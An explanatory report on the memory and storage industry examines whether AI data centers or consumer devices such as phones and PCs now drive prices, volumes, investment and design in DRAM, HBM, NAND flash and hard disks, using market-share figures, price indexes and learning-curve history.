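# Do data centers or consumer devices now drive progress in memory and storage?

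## Kinds of memory and storage, and how progress is measured

Computers hold data in two kinds of hardware, memory and storage. Memory holds the data a processor uses while a program runs. It is fast, costs more per bit, and usually loses its contents when the power goes off. Storage is slower and cheaper, and keeps data for years. For decades, makers of PCs, and later of phones, bought most of the world's memory chips, and the price per bit fell. Companies building data centers for artificial intelligence (AI) now outbid them, and the price per bit has risen several-fold within about a year. Whether data centers now drive progress in memory and storage depends on the kind of memory, how progress is measured, and what "drive" means.

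### DRAM, flash and hard disks

DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) is the fast working memory of computers and phones. Each cell stores one bit as electric charge on a capacitor, and a transistor controls access to it. The charge leaks away, so the chip has to rewrite every cell many times a second, and the data disappear without power.

Makers sell this cell in four main forms. DDR, now in its fifth generation (DDR5), serves PCs and servers. LPDDR runs at a lower voltage and suits phones. GDDR, used on graphics cards, is faster than LPDDR but uses more power. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM dies, small rectangles cut from a silicon wafer, placed beside an AI chip to move data to it very fast. "Conventional DRAM" means all DRAM except HBM.

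NAND flash keeps its data without power. Phones use it in a single package with its own controller, built to the eMMC or UFS standard. PCs and servers use it in solid-state drives (SSDs), which combine flash chips, a controller and the software that runs them; enterprise SSDs are built for data centers. Flash makers can store more bits in each cell, three in TLC and four in QLC, which lowers the cost per bit but somewhat reduces speed and endurance.

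Hard disks, the oldest of these technologies, record data on spinning magnetic platters. SSDs have mostly replaced them in notebooks and desktops, according to Micron's *2025 10-K* (2025), the annual report of the largest American memory maker. The remaining hard disks are mainly high-capacity drives called nearline drives. Cloud providers, the companies running the largest data centers, buy them for bulk storage.

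| Kind | In consumer devices | In data centers |
|---|---|---|
| DDR5 | Main memory of PCs | Main memory of servers |
| LPDDR | Main memory of phones and many laptops | Some servers, chiefly to save power |
| GDDR | Graphics cards and game consoles | Some AI chips |
| HBM | Practically none | AI chips |
| NAND flash | Built-in storage of phones, SSDs in PCs | Enterprise SSDs |
| Hard disks | External drives, a few PCs | Nearline hard disks |

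Few companies make memory or storage. In the third quarter of 2026 Samsung took 37.8% of the world's DRAM revenue, SK hynix 28.7% and Micron 20.6%, according to figures from the market researcher TrendForce reported in 박's *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (2026). A rival researcher, Counterpoint, put the Chinese maker CXMT at 9%, as reported in 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). Three small Taiwanese firms, Nanya, Winbond and PSMC, depend largely on older types of DRAM that the big three are abandoning. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron also make NAND flash, alongside Kioxia of Japan, Sandisk of the United States and YMTC of China. Seagate, Western Digital and Toshiba make the hard disks.

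### One wafer, several products

A memory factory can use largely the same machines to print DRAM cells on silicon wafers, whether the chips are for data centers or consumer devices. Micron's 1-beta process, for example, makes HBM3E for AI chips, DDR5 for servers and LPDDR5X for phones. The dies differ in layout, and HBM needs a good deal of extra packaging afterwards. But the company chooses how many wafers to start for each product, so phone makers and cloud providers compete for the same factory capacity.

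A bit of HBM takes about three times as much wafer area as a bit of DDR5, according to Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, who called this a "3-to-1 trade ratio" in *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025). S&P Global (2026) reported that by June 2026 the ratio was above three and rising with each generation, though its source was also a Micron executive. Suppose a factory uses 100 wafers to make DDR5, and each yields one unit of bits. If the maker moves 15 of those wafers to HBM, it gets 85 units of DDR5 and 5 of HBM, so total output falls from 100 units to 90 even though every machine is still running.

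Switching also takes time, so makers who shift capacity are betting on prices half a year ahead. In early spring 2021 the three large makers moved some capacity from phone DRAM to server DRAM, and TrendForce expected that capacity to yield its first server chips only in the fourth quarter, according to a release reposted on TechPowerUp. By then server buyers were running down their stocks, and demand was weakening.

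Suppliers were already putting server customers first in late 2025 and leaving PC makers with flat or smaller allocations, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Contract Price Nov. 2025* (2025). A year later the shift was still under way, and TrendForce thought the supply of PC DRAM might shrink in 2027, as reported by 蘇 (2026) in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*. According to the same outlook, shortages of components and of packaging and testing capacity limited this shift. Makers had raised the share of the smaller server modules that customers wanted, but the shortages kept supply from matching orders.

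NAND flash is made with a different process from DRAM, and a maker cannot convert a flash line to DRAM without changing much of the equipment. Flash and DRAM still compete for cleanroom space and investment. TrendForce blamed slow growth in flash supply on makers rearranging their capacity around DRAM and HBM, according to 박 (2026), in *D램 이어 낸드도 AI 특수…내년 생산량 절반 선점*. Hard disks are made in separate factories.

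### Four measures of progress

Progress in memory can mean a lower price per bit, a lower manufacturing cost per bit, more bits shipped, or faster data transfer. Lately, some of these measures have improved while others have worsened.

Price per bit is what the buyer pays. Analysts usually estimate it as the average selling price, which is revenue divided by bits sold. Growth in revenue therefore splits into two factors:

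(1 + growth in revenue) = (1 + growth in average selling price) × (1 + growth in bits)

Choi (2026), in *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record*, reported for Counterpoint that NAND flash revenue rose 23% in the third quarter of 2026 over the previous quarter, while bit shipments, the total capacity of the chips sold, rose 6%. The rest of the revenue growth came from a rise of about 16% in the average selling price (1.16 × 1.06 ≈ 1.23). Using revenue to measure output would therefore overstate the growth almost fourfold.

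The average selling price is also flawed, because it changes with the mix of products sold. SK hynix shipped about as many bits of flash that quarter as in the previous one, but its average selling price rose by a little over 20%, partly because it sold more enterprise SSDs, according to 권 (2026), in *3분기 글로벌 낸드 매출 역대 최대⋯삼성전자 1위*. The increase therefore doesn't mean that any customer paid 20% more for the same drive.

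Cost per bit is what the maker spends to produce one bit: roughly, the cost of processing a wafer divided by the number of working bits on it. It falls when engineers shrink the cells, stack more layers of flash or spoil fewer dies, and over long periods it has tended to fall as total output grows, a pattern called a learning curve. Makers seldom publish it. They do publish gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of the goods sold, and that is enough to link the two. If P is price per bit, C cost per bit and m gross margin, then m = (P − C) / P, and rearranging gives

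price = cost / (1 − gross margin)

A hypothetical memory maker spends $2.00 to produce a gigabyte and sells it for $2.50, a gross margin of 20%. A year later, a better process has cut the cost to $1.80, but memory is scarce and buyers pay $7.50, which raises the margin to 76%. The price has tripled while the cost has fallen by 10%. A buyer would conclude that progress had reversed, even though an engineer at the factory would consider it an ordinary good year.

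Real margins have moved on this scale. Micron's gross margin was 56.8% in the quarter it reported in December 2025, when the company expected "higher price, lower cost" in the months ahead. By its last fiscal quarter of 2026, the margin had reached 87%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*. By the identity, Micron's average price rose from about 2.3 times its cost to about 7.7 times. We can't tell from the ratio alone how much of that change came from price and how much from cost. Rounding also matters at such high margins, because the implied price differs by 8% between a margin of 86% and one of 87%. Cost here is an accounting figure that includes factory depreciation but excludes research.

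Bit shipments measure how much memory capacity reaches buyers. They can grow even while prices rise. A maker's revenue can also grow while its shipments fall, as happened in late 2025 at Micron's mobile and PC unit, where revenue rose 13% in a quarter on fewer bits.

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data that can move between memory and processor per second. For a single device, it equals the number of data connections times the speed of each. A stack of HBM4 has 2,048 connections, and Micron runs each at a little over 11 gigabits per second, so a 36-gigabyte stack delivers about 2.8 terabytes per second. A common DDR5 module for a PC has a similar capacity but only 64 connections, each running at 6.4 gigabits per second, so it delivers about 51 gigabytes per second. The stack has about 55 times the module's bandwidth, a difference that counting bits would not show.

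Bandwidth needs a denominator before it can measure progress. Total bandwidth, summed over all the memory that makers ship, rises whenever buyers spend enough. Bandwidth per dollar may not:

bandwidth per dollar = (bandwidth per gigabyte) / (price per gigabyte)

If a new generation of memory delivers 50% more bandwidth per gigabyte but the price per gigabyte doubles, a dollar buys 25% less bandwidth. Measured progress therefore depends on whether bandwidth is divided by gigabytes, dollars or another unit, such as processor cores. Micron notes in its annual report that bandwidth per processor core in servers has been falling, because chip designers have added cores faster than memory has sped up.

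### Contract prices, spot prices and units

Makers sell most memory at contract prices, which they settle with large buyers every month or quarter. Small lots trade daily at spot prices. Contract prices are confidential, so DRAMeXchange, a division of TrendForce, surveys both buyers and makers to learn them. It publishes only a high, a low and an average, because terms vary with order size and the relationship between the firms.

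Spot and contract prices can move in opposite directions for months. TrendForce's *Spot and Contract Prices Split Ways* (2019) reports that in July 2019 spot prices for DRAM rose 24% while the contract price of a mainstream 8-gigabyte module fell from $28.50 to $25.50. It judged the spot market too small to absorb makers' unsold stock. TrendForce's *DRAM Contract Price Mar. 2026* (2026) reports the reverse for early 2026, when weak retail sales pulled spot prices down while PC contract prices soared. Falling prices in shops at that time were poor evidence of what Dell or a cloud provider was paying.

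Contract prices are even harder to interpret because of long-term agreements, which reserve volume for several years and often limit how far prices can move. In 2025 Micron still described its own agreements as loose, with price and quantity open to periodic negotiation. TrendForce estimates that price caps covered about half of all DRAM purchases by late 2026. An average contract price now combines capped and uncapped deals, so it probably understates what a new customer would pay.

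A simpler mistake is to confuse gigabits (Gb) with gigabytes (GB), which are eight times larger. The industry describes chips in gigabits and finished modules in gigabytes, so a 4 GB module contains eight 4 Gb chips. In the spring of 2017 such a module had a contract price of about $27, equivalent to $3.06 per chip, according to I-Connect007's *Overall DRAM Market to See Upward Price Trajectory Through 2017*. Eight chips at that price come to $24.48, and the circuit board and assembly account for the rest. Counterpoint's average selling price for DRAM in the third quarter of 2026, $1.90 per gigabit, equals $15.20 per gigabyte. Even manufacturers confuse the units. Micron's annual report describes a server module built on a "32GB" die, but the die holds 32 gigabits.

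### What it could mean to drive progress

A class of buyers might "drive" progress in memory and storage in at least five senses. Data centers or consumer devices can do so in some of these senses but not others.

1. Revenue: who pays most of the money that makers take in?
2. Bits: who takes most of the capacity that makers ship?
3. Price: whose bids set the price, in the sense that it would drop if they stopped bidding?
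4. Finance: whose money pays for new factories, whether through makers' profits, advance payments or firm commitments to buy?
5. Design: whose needs shape the next products?

A company's share of bits shipped can differ from its share of revenue because the price per bit varies across markets. YMTC shipped 16% of the world's flash bits in the third quarter of 2026 but earned only 13% of the revenue. Counterpoint attributed the gap to YMTC's small share of server products. Data centers may therefore lead in flash revenue well before they lead in bits.

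The price test looks at whose additional orders move prices, and these buyers can be a fairly small group. TrendForce attributed the rise in conventional DRAM prices that quarter to North American cloud providers, who ordered more server memory even after settling their long-term agreements. This suggests that data centers were driving prices, but PC makers also kept buying heavily going into the fourth quarter because they feared shortages in 2027, and TrendForce counted their orders as support for prices too. The difference was clearer in flash, where price rises were accelerating for enterprise SSDs, while phone makers already had stock and ordered only the minimum needed to keep their suppliers.

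Profit margins complicate the finance test. Micron's mobile and PC unit was the only one of its four units to ship less memory in the summer of 2026, but it had the highest operating margin, at 88%, compared with 76% for the unit that sells HBM and serves the largest cloud providers. A dollar of sales to phone makers therefore left Micron with more to invest than a dollar of sales to cloud providers. Data centers may still supply more of the money overall, and their multi-year commitments may do more to persuade a board to build.

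HBM is designed for AI chips and similar processors, so it is easy to tell which market drives its design. LPDDR is harder to classify because engineers developed it for phones, but data centers are now shaping its latest packaging. Micron sells it in server modules that draw a third of the power of DDR modules.

There are three competing views of how these tests come out. The first is that data centers have replaced consumers as the buyers driving progress, since they outbid everyone else and spend on a scale no phone maker can match. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory will take 47% of the largest cloud providers' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. The second is that consumer devices still help costs fall, because phones and PCs provide much of the production volume that lets makers refine their processes and spread the expense of new ones. The third is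 that buyers set prices while engineering and supply set costs, so a change of customer can triple the price of a bit with little effect on the cost of making it.

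## The case that data centers have replaced consumers as the driving buyers

Supporters of this view argue that companies building data centers now decide what memory makers produce and what everyone else pays. These companies buy more than any other group and would rather pay a high price than leave an AI project waiting for parts, so phone and PC makers have to match their bids. TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026) reports that because cloud providers accept higher prices to secure supply, "other application segments must follow suit to maintain allocation."

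The argument also explains why ordinary memory became expensive, not only the memory beside AI chips. In late 2025 AI companies were shifting from training models toward running them for customers, and cloud providers responded by building general-purpose servers as well as AI servers. TrendForce reported that cloud providers' orders had been concentrated on HBM, LPDDR5X and the largest server modules, but spread to server modules of many sizes. Those modules compete with PC memory for wafers.

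Memory makers promote this account and gain from it. David Goeckeler, the chief executive of Sandisk, told investors in October 2026 that customers had underestimated how much flash their infrastructure needs and that many had come back to order more, according to 赵 in *闪迪电话会*. Customers who believe this are more likely to sign multi-year contracts, and investors who believe it will pay more for Sandisk's shares. The company bought back $5 billion of its shares that quarter. Irving Tan, who runs Western Digital, made a similar pitch for hard disks, saying that every AI workload creates data that someone has to store, so storage is a more durable business than computing. Either executive may be right, but sales figures are better evidence than their forecasts.

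### DRAM: about half the bits

DRAM makers' worldwide revenue grew 3.6-fold, from $53.6 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025 to $192.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, mostly because prices rose. Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026), which reports the later figure from TrendForce, attributes that quarter's rise in contract prices mainly to North American cloud providers' extra orders for server modules.

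| DRAM revenue, $ billion | Q4 2025 | Q3 2026 | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 19.3 | 72.8 | 3.8 |
| SK hynix | 17.2 | 55.3 | 3.2 |
| Micron | 12.0 | 39.8 | 3.3 |
| Nanya | 0.97 | 4.18 | 4.3 |
| Winbond | 0.30 | 1.49 | 5.0 |
| World total | 53.6 | 192.6 | 3.6 |

Revenue grew fastest at Nanya and Winbond, although AI servers don't use the older types of DRAM they mainly sell. If only data centers' own purchases had grown, these two firms should have grown slowest. Revenue growth is a poor guide to who is buying, because a shortage that begins in server memory also raises the revenue of companies that sell very little of it.

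TrendForce estimates that HBM and RDIMMs, the standard memory modules for servers, will make up 51% of the DRAM bits supplied in 2026, according to Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026). This figure leaves out the LPDDR in some servers, so the data center share is probably a little higher. It includes modules for companies that run their own servers, so cloud providers' share alone is lower. TrendForce expects the supply of server DRAM and HBM bits to grow another 27% in 2027.

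Data centers take a larger share of factory capacity than of bits, because a bit of HBM needs about three times the wafer area of a bit of conventional DRAM. If HBM made up 10 points of data centers' 51% share of bits, data centers would use 30 + 41 = 71 units of wafer area against 49 for everyone else, or 59% of the total. The 10 points are illustrative, but any plausible figure for HBM raises the data center share.

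In the quarter Micron reported in December 2025, its two data center units brought in about 56% of revenue, and its mobile and PC unit brought in 31%. TechInsights' *McClean Report April 2026* (2026) says that across the memory industry, AI parts sell in small numbers but bring in most of the revenue because their prices are soaring. TechInsights analyzes chips but doesn't make them, so it is a somewhat more independent source than Micron.

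Data centers have become the largest group of buyers, and on these figures they reached a majority only recently. They have not replaced consumers, since nearly half of all DRAM bits still go into phones, PCs, cars, game consoles and other devices.

### Flash: close to half, and most of the growth

Flash is at an earlier stage of the same shift. Goeckeler estimated that data centers have grown from about 20% of the industry a decade ago to nearly half today, and Sandisk expects them to pass 55% in 2027. 赵 reports the estimate as a share of the "industry total," which could mean bits or revenue. The two shares would differ because makers earn more per bit from enterprise SSDs than from most other flash products.

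Samsung's flash revenue was $28.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 27.9% of the market, according to TrendForce figures that 박 reported. That puts the whole market at about $100 billion. If Sandisk's "nearly half" refers to revenue, data centers spent a little under $50 billion on flash that quarter. TrendForce attributed the market's growth to enterprise SSDs for AI servers, which more than made up for falling demand from phones and PCs. Micron's revenue from data center SSDs was over ten times the figure a year earlier.

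Sandisk's accounts divide revenue by type of customer, so they offer a check on what its chief executive says. "Edge" covers flash sold to makers of phones, PCs, cars and other devices, and "consumer" covers products sold in shops under Sandisk's brand. The earlier quarter's figures below are calculated from the growth rates the company gave.

| Sandisk revenue, $ billion | Previous quarter | Quarter reported October 2026 | Share of latest total |
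|---|---|---|---|
| Data center | 3.0 | 4.8 | 44% |
| Edge | 5.4 | 5.8 | 53% |
| Consumer | 0.56 | 0.40 | 4% |

Data centers supplied almost nine-tenths of the increase in Sandisk's revenue, and their share of the total rose from a third to 44% in a single quarter. Hsiao (2026), in *Sandisk's data center expansion widens the gap with consumer storage*, warned against reading these results as a general recovery in flash, because the consumer business shrank. Edge customers still paid Sandisk a billion dollars more than data centers did. Sandisk has about 11% of the flash market and may not be typical, but its accounts suggest that data centers make up nearly half of sales and that it is too early to say they have replaced consumers.

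Sandisk bases its longer forecast on how language models run. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. To avoid repeating calculations, the system stores intermediate results in a KV cache, which grows with the length of the text. Longer prompts and assistants that remember earlier conversations make the cache larger, and flash can hold the parts that don't need the fastest memory. Goeckeler predicted that by the end of the decade KV caches would take up about a third of the flash in AI data centers, and that AI data centers alone would form a market nearly as large as today's entire flash market. KV caches do grow this way, but his figure for the size of the market is a guess, and Sandisk hopes to supply that market.

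### Hard disks: the shift that came first

Data centers became the main buyers of hard disks some time ago. Western Digital earned 88% of its revenue from cloud customers, 7% from PCs and similar client devices, and 5% from consumers in the quarter that ended on October 2, 2026, according to ServerNews' *Western Digital увеличила квартальную выручку и прибыль в полтора раза* (2026). The company shipped 248 exabytes (an exabyte is a million terabytes) that quarter, 223 of them on nearline drives. At Seagate, data centers accounted for 80% of revenue a year earlier, according to Seagate's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). That figure covers nearline drives sold to cloud providers, other companies and operators of video systems.

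Western Digital's price per terabyte then rose quickly. Its quarterly revenue grew 55% in a year, from $2.82 billion to $4.38 billion, while the capacity it shipped grew only 22%. Revenue per terabyte therefore rose 28%, from about $13.80 to $17.70. In *西部数据电话会*, 鲍 reported that the company's finance chief gave the same percentage and said the annual increase a quarter earlier had been in the teens. Mellor (2026), in *Seagate HAMRing customers*, described the same pattern at Seagate, which was earning more per terabyte as it sold more capacity to the largest cloud providers.

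The mix of Western Digital's buyers hardly changed as its prices rose, so it can't explain the increase. Nearline drives made up 90% of its capacity both in the later quarter and a year earlier, when a terabyte was still cheap. The balance between orders and output did change. Cloud providers wanted more, and Tan promised investors that Western Digital would meet demand by fitting more data on each disk, without building capacity to make more drives. In the company's fiscal year 2026, its gross margin rose from 38.8% to 48.9%, so the average price went from 1.63 to 1.96 times cost, and much of the increase became profit.

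Hard disks are also an imperfect precedent because consumers left that market for SSDs rather than being outbid. Phone and PC makers have no such alternative to DRAM or flash. They can only pay more, put less memory in each device, or sell fewer devices.

Data centers dominate the disk business, but the rest of it has grown too. Seagate's Edge IoT business, which serves customers other than data centers, had revenue of $697 million in the quarter reported in July 2026, up 20% from a year earlier, according to DIGITIMES.

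### How much of cloud spending goes on memory

TrendForce forecasts that memory's share of the large cloud providers' capital spending will rise from 47% in 2026 to 68% in 2027. If it is right, these few companies will spend more on memory in 2027 than on processors, networks, buildings and power equipment combined.

The estimate covers DRAM and NAND flash but not hard disks. It also appears to count memory that cloud providers buy indirectly. Evertiq lists the DRAM products that TrendForce tracked for these customers as server DDR5, LPDDR5X and HBM4, and HBM reaches a cloud provider inside an AI chip designed by Nvidia or another company. 高 (2026), in *記憶體合約價飆升 預估明年占主要CSP資本支出比重高達68%*, reported that TrendForce expected costly memory to give Nvidia a reason to raise its prices. The meaning of the 47% therefore depends on whether it values HBM at the memory maker's price or at the price Nvidia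 charges, which includes Nvidia's profit.

Other TrendForce forecasts can be used to test the estimate. In August 2026 the firm expected nine companies (Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu) to invest over $886.7 billion in 2026, nearly 90% of it by the five American ones, according to Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026). It expected their investment to grow another 50% in 2027. In November it forecast 2027 revenue of $1.15 trillion for DRAM, up 69%, and $419.3 billion for flash, up 29%, according to 권's *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어* (2026). Those growth rates imply 2026 revenue of about $680 billion for DRAM and $325 billion for flash.

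| $ billion, except shares | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending of nine cloud providers | 887 | 1,330 |
| Memory's share, according to TrendForce | 47% | 68% |
| Implied spending on memory | 417 | 904 |
| Implied spending on everything else | 470 | 426 |
| World revenue from DRAM and flash | 1,006 | 1,569 |
| Nine providers' share of that revenue | 41% | 58% |

The estimate for 2026 passes the test. Nine companies would account for about 41% of all memory revenue, or 45% using TrendForce's newer spending forecast of $957 billion, reported in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. These shares are high but consistent with servers taking 51% of DRAM bits and nearly half of flash. Many other organizations also run data centers, so if the 47% is correct, data centers together probably account for more than half of the industry's revenue.

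The figure for 2027 is much harder to believe. It implies that cloud providers would spend 9% less on everything except memory in a year when their total spending grows by 50%. The newer forecast raises that growth to 60%, but they would still spend about 3% less on everything else. A company that buys more AI chips normally also needs more buildings, power and network equipment to use them.

Prices would also have to rise sharply. Spending on memory would grow by 117% between the two years, while TrendForce expects only 27% more server DRAM and HBM bits. If the nine companies also bought 27% more bits, their average price per bit would have to rise by about 71%. Server DDR5 can't account for that alone. If its price stayed at its late-2026 level throughout 2027, its annual average would rise by only about 21%, by Evertiq's quarterly figures. Most of the rest would have to come from HBM,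 whose contract prices TrendForce expected to rise by 70–140%. Flash would offset some of the increase, because TrendForce has since forecast that flash prices will start falling in 2027.

Mixing forecasts from different months adds some error, because TrendForce lowered its revenue forecasts in November. Forecasts in this market also go out of date quickly. In April, TechInsights expected 2026 memory sales of $706 billion, about $300 billion less than TrendForce's figures now imply. The 47% is a reasonable estimate for now, while the 68% is better read as an indication of how high TrendForce thought HBM prices might go.

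Cloud providers are less sensitive to price than phone makers, but they don't have to accept such a bill, either. They could raise their budgets again, but 高 also lists ways for them to use less memory: smaller server modules, less HBM on future AI chips, and experimental chips with a model's structure built into the circuits.

### How phone and PC makers lose the bidding

Makers of cheap phones struggle to compete for memory because it takes up so much of the phone's price. At the third quarter's average DRAM price of $15.20 per gigabyte, 4 gigabytes cost about $61, or about 30% of the price of a $200 phone, before the maker has paid for flash, a screen or a processor. These figures are approximate because phone memory doesn't cost exactly the industry average, which includes HBM. The maker can raise the price and lose customers, cut the memory and sell a worse phone, or stop making the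 model.

IDC, another market researcher, expects all of this to affect sales. It forecasts that the average price of a smartphone will rise about 29% in 2026 (Android Authority, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*). It expects shipments of phones and PCs to each fall about 14%, then fall again in 2027. The steepest drop is in phones priced under $200, from 533 million sold in 2025 to a forecast of about 180 million in 2027. Part of the increase in the average price therefore comes from the loss of cheap phones, so a buyer comparing two similar phones may see a smaller rise. IDC also estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of the available memory capacity.

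Flash makers and outside analysts disagree about how much flash each device will contain. Sandisk expects PC sales to fall by a single-digit percentage in 2027 but the total storage in those PCs to grow, which would require more flash in each one. According to 권, TrendForce expects PC and phone makers to put less flash in each device to avoid raising prices further. TrendForce's forecast seems more likely because device makers are under cost pressure, and Sandisk has an obvious interest in predicting growth.

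Crucial, the brand under which Micron sold memory modules and SSDs to people who build or upgrade their own computers, is the best-known consumer business dropped in favor of data centers. In December 2025, with capacity scarce, Micron announced that it would close the business and stop shipping to shops by the end of February 2026. It said it wanted to improve supply for larger customers in faster-growing markets.

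But the closure is weaker evidence than it looks, because Micron stopped selling to individuals but kept selling to phone and PC makers. By the summer of 2026, it was earning higher margins on those makers' orders than on orders from the largest cloud providers. Similarly, Sandisk's sales through shops fell 29% in a quarter while its sales to device makers rose 7%. Large device makers can still get memory if they pay enough, while households, small computer shops and makers of cheap phones are dropping out of the market.

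### Scoring the view on the five tests

| Test | DRAM | NAND flash | Hard disks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Yes, probably over half | Nearly | Yes, 80–90% |
| Bits | Yes, just over half | Nearly | Yes, about 90% |
| Price | Yes, for the recent rise | Yes | Yes |
| Finance | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Design | HBM and server modules | Increasingly | Yes |

The view is strongest on price. Extra orders for server modules are one piece of evidence, and cuts in data center orders are another. Late in 2026 Chinese cloud providers began cutting their orders for the next year because they were short of AI chips and already had large stocks, 권 reported. In DRAM, North American cloud providers quickly took up what the Chinese had given up, and TrendForce still expected prices to rise, though more slowly. In flash, the cuts were larger than the extra American orders. TrendForce then forecast that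 flash contract prices would fall by up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027, and that the decline would spread to all flash products from the second quarter. The Chinese cuts aren't the only cause, because makers also plan to produce 25–30% more flash that year and consumer demand is weak. Still, of the two markets, the price forecast turned down only in flash, where other data centers didn't fully replace the lost Chinese orders.

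Consumers still have some influence over prices. Data centers drove prices up by taking so much of the supply, but when supply is fixed, prices can rise only until enough buyers give up, and the buyers now giving up are phone and PC makers. TrendForce attributed the slower rise in DRAM prices in the fourth quarter of 2026 to the limit on what these companies can absorb and to price caps in long-term agreements.

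The financial case for data centers as the driving buyers is weaker than the revenue figures suggest, because so little of the new money goes into factories. Sandisk spent $378 million on capital investment in the same quarter that it spent $5 billion on its own shares. TrendForce expects the whole flash industry to invest $29.9 billion in 2027, about 7% of that year's forecast revenue. Western Digital plans to spend slightly more than its usual 4–6% of revenue over the next two years, on recording heads, disk surfaces and automation. Data centers' orders are certainly large enough to pay for new factories, but with margins this high, phone makers' orders are too. Cloud providers differ from phone makers in making longer commitments.

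Data centers' influence on design varies by product. Western Digital expects drives from its new 40-terabyte generation to make up half of its nearline shipments by early 2027, and two of the largest cloud providers are testing its first drives that use a laser to heat the disk while writing (heat-assisted magnetic recording, or HAMR). Few households need such drives. Sandisk's next generation of flash includes one chip for demanding workloads and another for maximum density. Both suit AI data centers, but phones and PCs will also benefit from denser flash. In DRAM, data centers dictate the design of HBM but still share DDR5 and LPDDR with PCs and phones.

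## The case that consumer devices still support falling costs

The cost of making a bit of memory depends partly on how many bits the maker has already produced. Phones, PCs, cars and other devices still take nearly half of all DRAM bits and at least half of all flash. The argument for consumer devices is that this volume keeps costs falling, even if data centers now set the price.

Part of this argument is decades old. In the 1980s, American officials and chip companies called DRAM a "technology driver," meaning that experience gained in mass-producing it lowered the cost of other chips. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) lists several such statements, including a 1983 statement by the Semiconductor Industry Association that DRAM let firms cut costs in virtually every other product line. These statements were about a type of chip rather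 than its buyers, although PC makers bought most of it. The argument about today's buyers combines the same idea with recent sales figures.

### PCs, music players and phones

PCs took between 65% and 85% of the world's DRAM from the 1980s through the 2000s, according to IHS research reported by Supply Chain Connect (2013). Dale Ford of IHS said that DRAM makers had planned their technology, factories and products around PC customers for 30 years. The range looks too high for the late 2000s, at least when measured in bits. An earlier IHS release, reproduced by DV Hardware (2012), puts PCs' average share of DRAM bits at about 55% from 2008 to 2011. That share first fell below half in the second quarter of 2012, when it was 49%.

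DRAM demand was shifting from PCs to other consumer devices. IHS expected phones and tablets to account for 27% of DRAM bits by the end of 2013, up from 14% in early 2012, and to overtake PCs in DRAM spending by 2015.

Falling prices also led PC makers to put more memory in each machine. Weak PC demand and growing supply pushed DRAM prices down in 2010, according to the research firm iSuppli, as reported by eWeek. Memory per PC grew 24% that year, and iSuppli forecast growth of more than 33% in 2011. The larger orders per machine led to more output, which helped lower the cost of the next batch of memory.

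Flash had a similar start with music players. In November 2005 Apple (2005) announced agreements with Hynix, Intel, Micron, Samsung and Toshiba to secure flash through 2010. It planned to prepay $1.25 billion within three months, mainly to build enough iPods. By the finance test, a consumer electronics company was then doing what cloud providers do now. The economist Kenneth Flamm found that chipmakers after 2000 introduced new generations of manufacturing technology in flash before DRAM, and that flash became the best-selling commodity chip around 2012.

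### Prices fell quickly until about 2011

In *Measuring Moore's Law*, Flamm (2017) compiled price indexes covering four decades. The DRAM figures up to 1999 come from worldwide average selling prices. The later DRAM figures and all the flash figures come from the Bank of Korea's index of export contracts in dollars.

| Period | DRAM price, change per year | Flash price, change per year |
|---|---|---|
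| 1974–1980 | −46% | |
| 1980–1985 | −43% | |
| 1985–1990 | −25% | |
| 1990–1995 | −17% | |
| 1995–1999 | −46% | |
| 1999–2005 | −29% | −31% (from 2001) |
| 2005–2011 | −38% | −27% |
| 2011–2016 | +2% | −13% |

A price that falls 46% a year for six years ends at about 2.5% of where it began. DRAM prices fell much more slowly from 1985 to 1995, even though PC makers were buying most of the DRAM. Flamm attributes the slower decline to trade disputes over memory chips. Irwin and Klenow estimated that a 1986 agreement between the United States and Japan, which led Japanese makers to cut output, had about the same effect on two generations of DRAM as a 25% rise in those makers' costs. A large consumer market was evidently not enough to keep prices falling fast when governments restricted supply.

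The slowdown in the 2010s looks milder in retail prices. AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* uses advertised prices collected by the computer scientist John McCallum and adjusts them for inflation. The price of a gigabyte fell 36% a year on average between 1957 and 2018, or by a factor of ten about every five years. From 2010 onward it fell only 15% a year, and a second dataset gives 12%. The gap between these figures and the Korean index may come from inflation, different starting years, and the difference between retail and contract prices. Both kinds of data show the decline slowing by more than half.

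Stanford's *Memory Prices* extends McCallum's list to 2026 using the price of the cheapest new memory module sold on Amazon each month. It is a good record of what a careful shopper could pay, but it excludes contract prices.

DRAM makers' costs kept falling while the Korean price index was flat, but more slowly than before. Flamm calculated from Micron's investor presentations that the company's cost per gigabit of DRAM fell about 30% a year before 2012, 15–20% a year in 2013–2015, and 10–15% a year in 2015–2017. This slowdown weakens the argument for consumer devices because it came while phones and PCs were still the main market. IHS's forecast for 2015 implies that together they would account for about 60% of DRAM sales. That volume couldn't make up for the growing difficulty of shrinking DRAM cells.

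### The learning curve

The learning curve relates cost to volume by a simple formula:

cost = a × Q^(−b)

Here Q is the maker's cumulative output, a is the cost of the first unit, and b measures how steeply costs fall. Each doubling of Q cuts unit cost by the fraction 1 − 2^(−b), called the learning rate. A learning rate of 20% corresponds to b ≈ 0.32.

In chip factories, much of the learning raises yield, the share of chips that work. Irwin and Klenow note that as much as 90% of output can be defective early in a product's life, and under 10% later. If the cost of processing a wafer stays the same, a rise in yield from 10% to 90% cuts the cost per working chip by almost nine-tenths.

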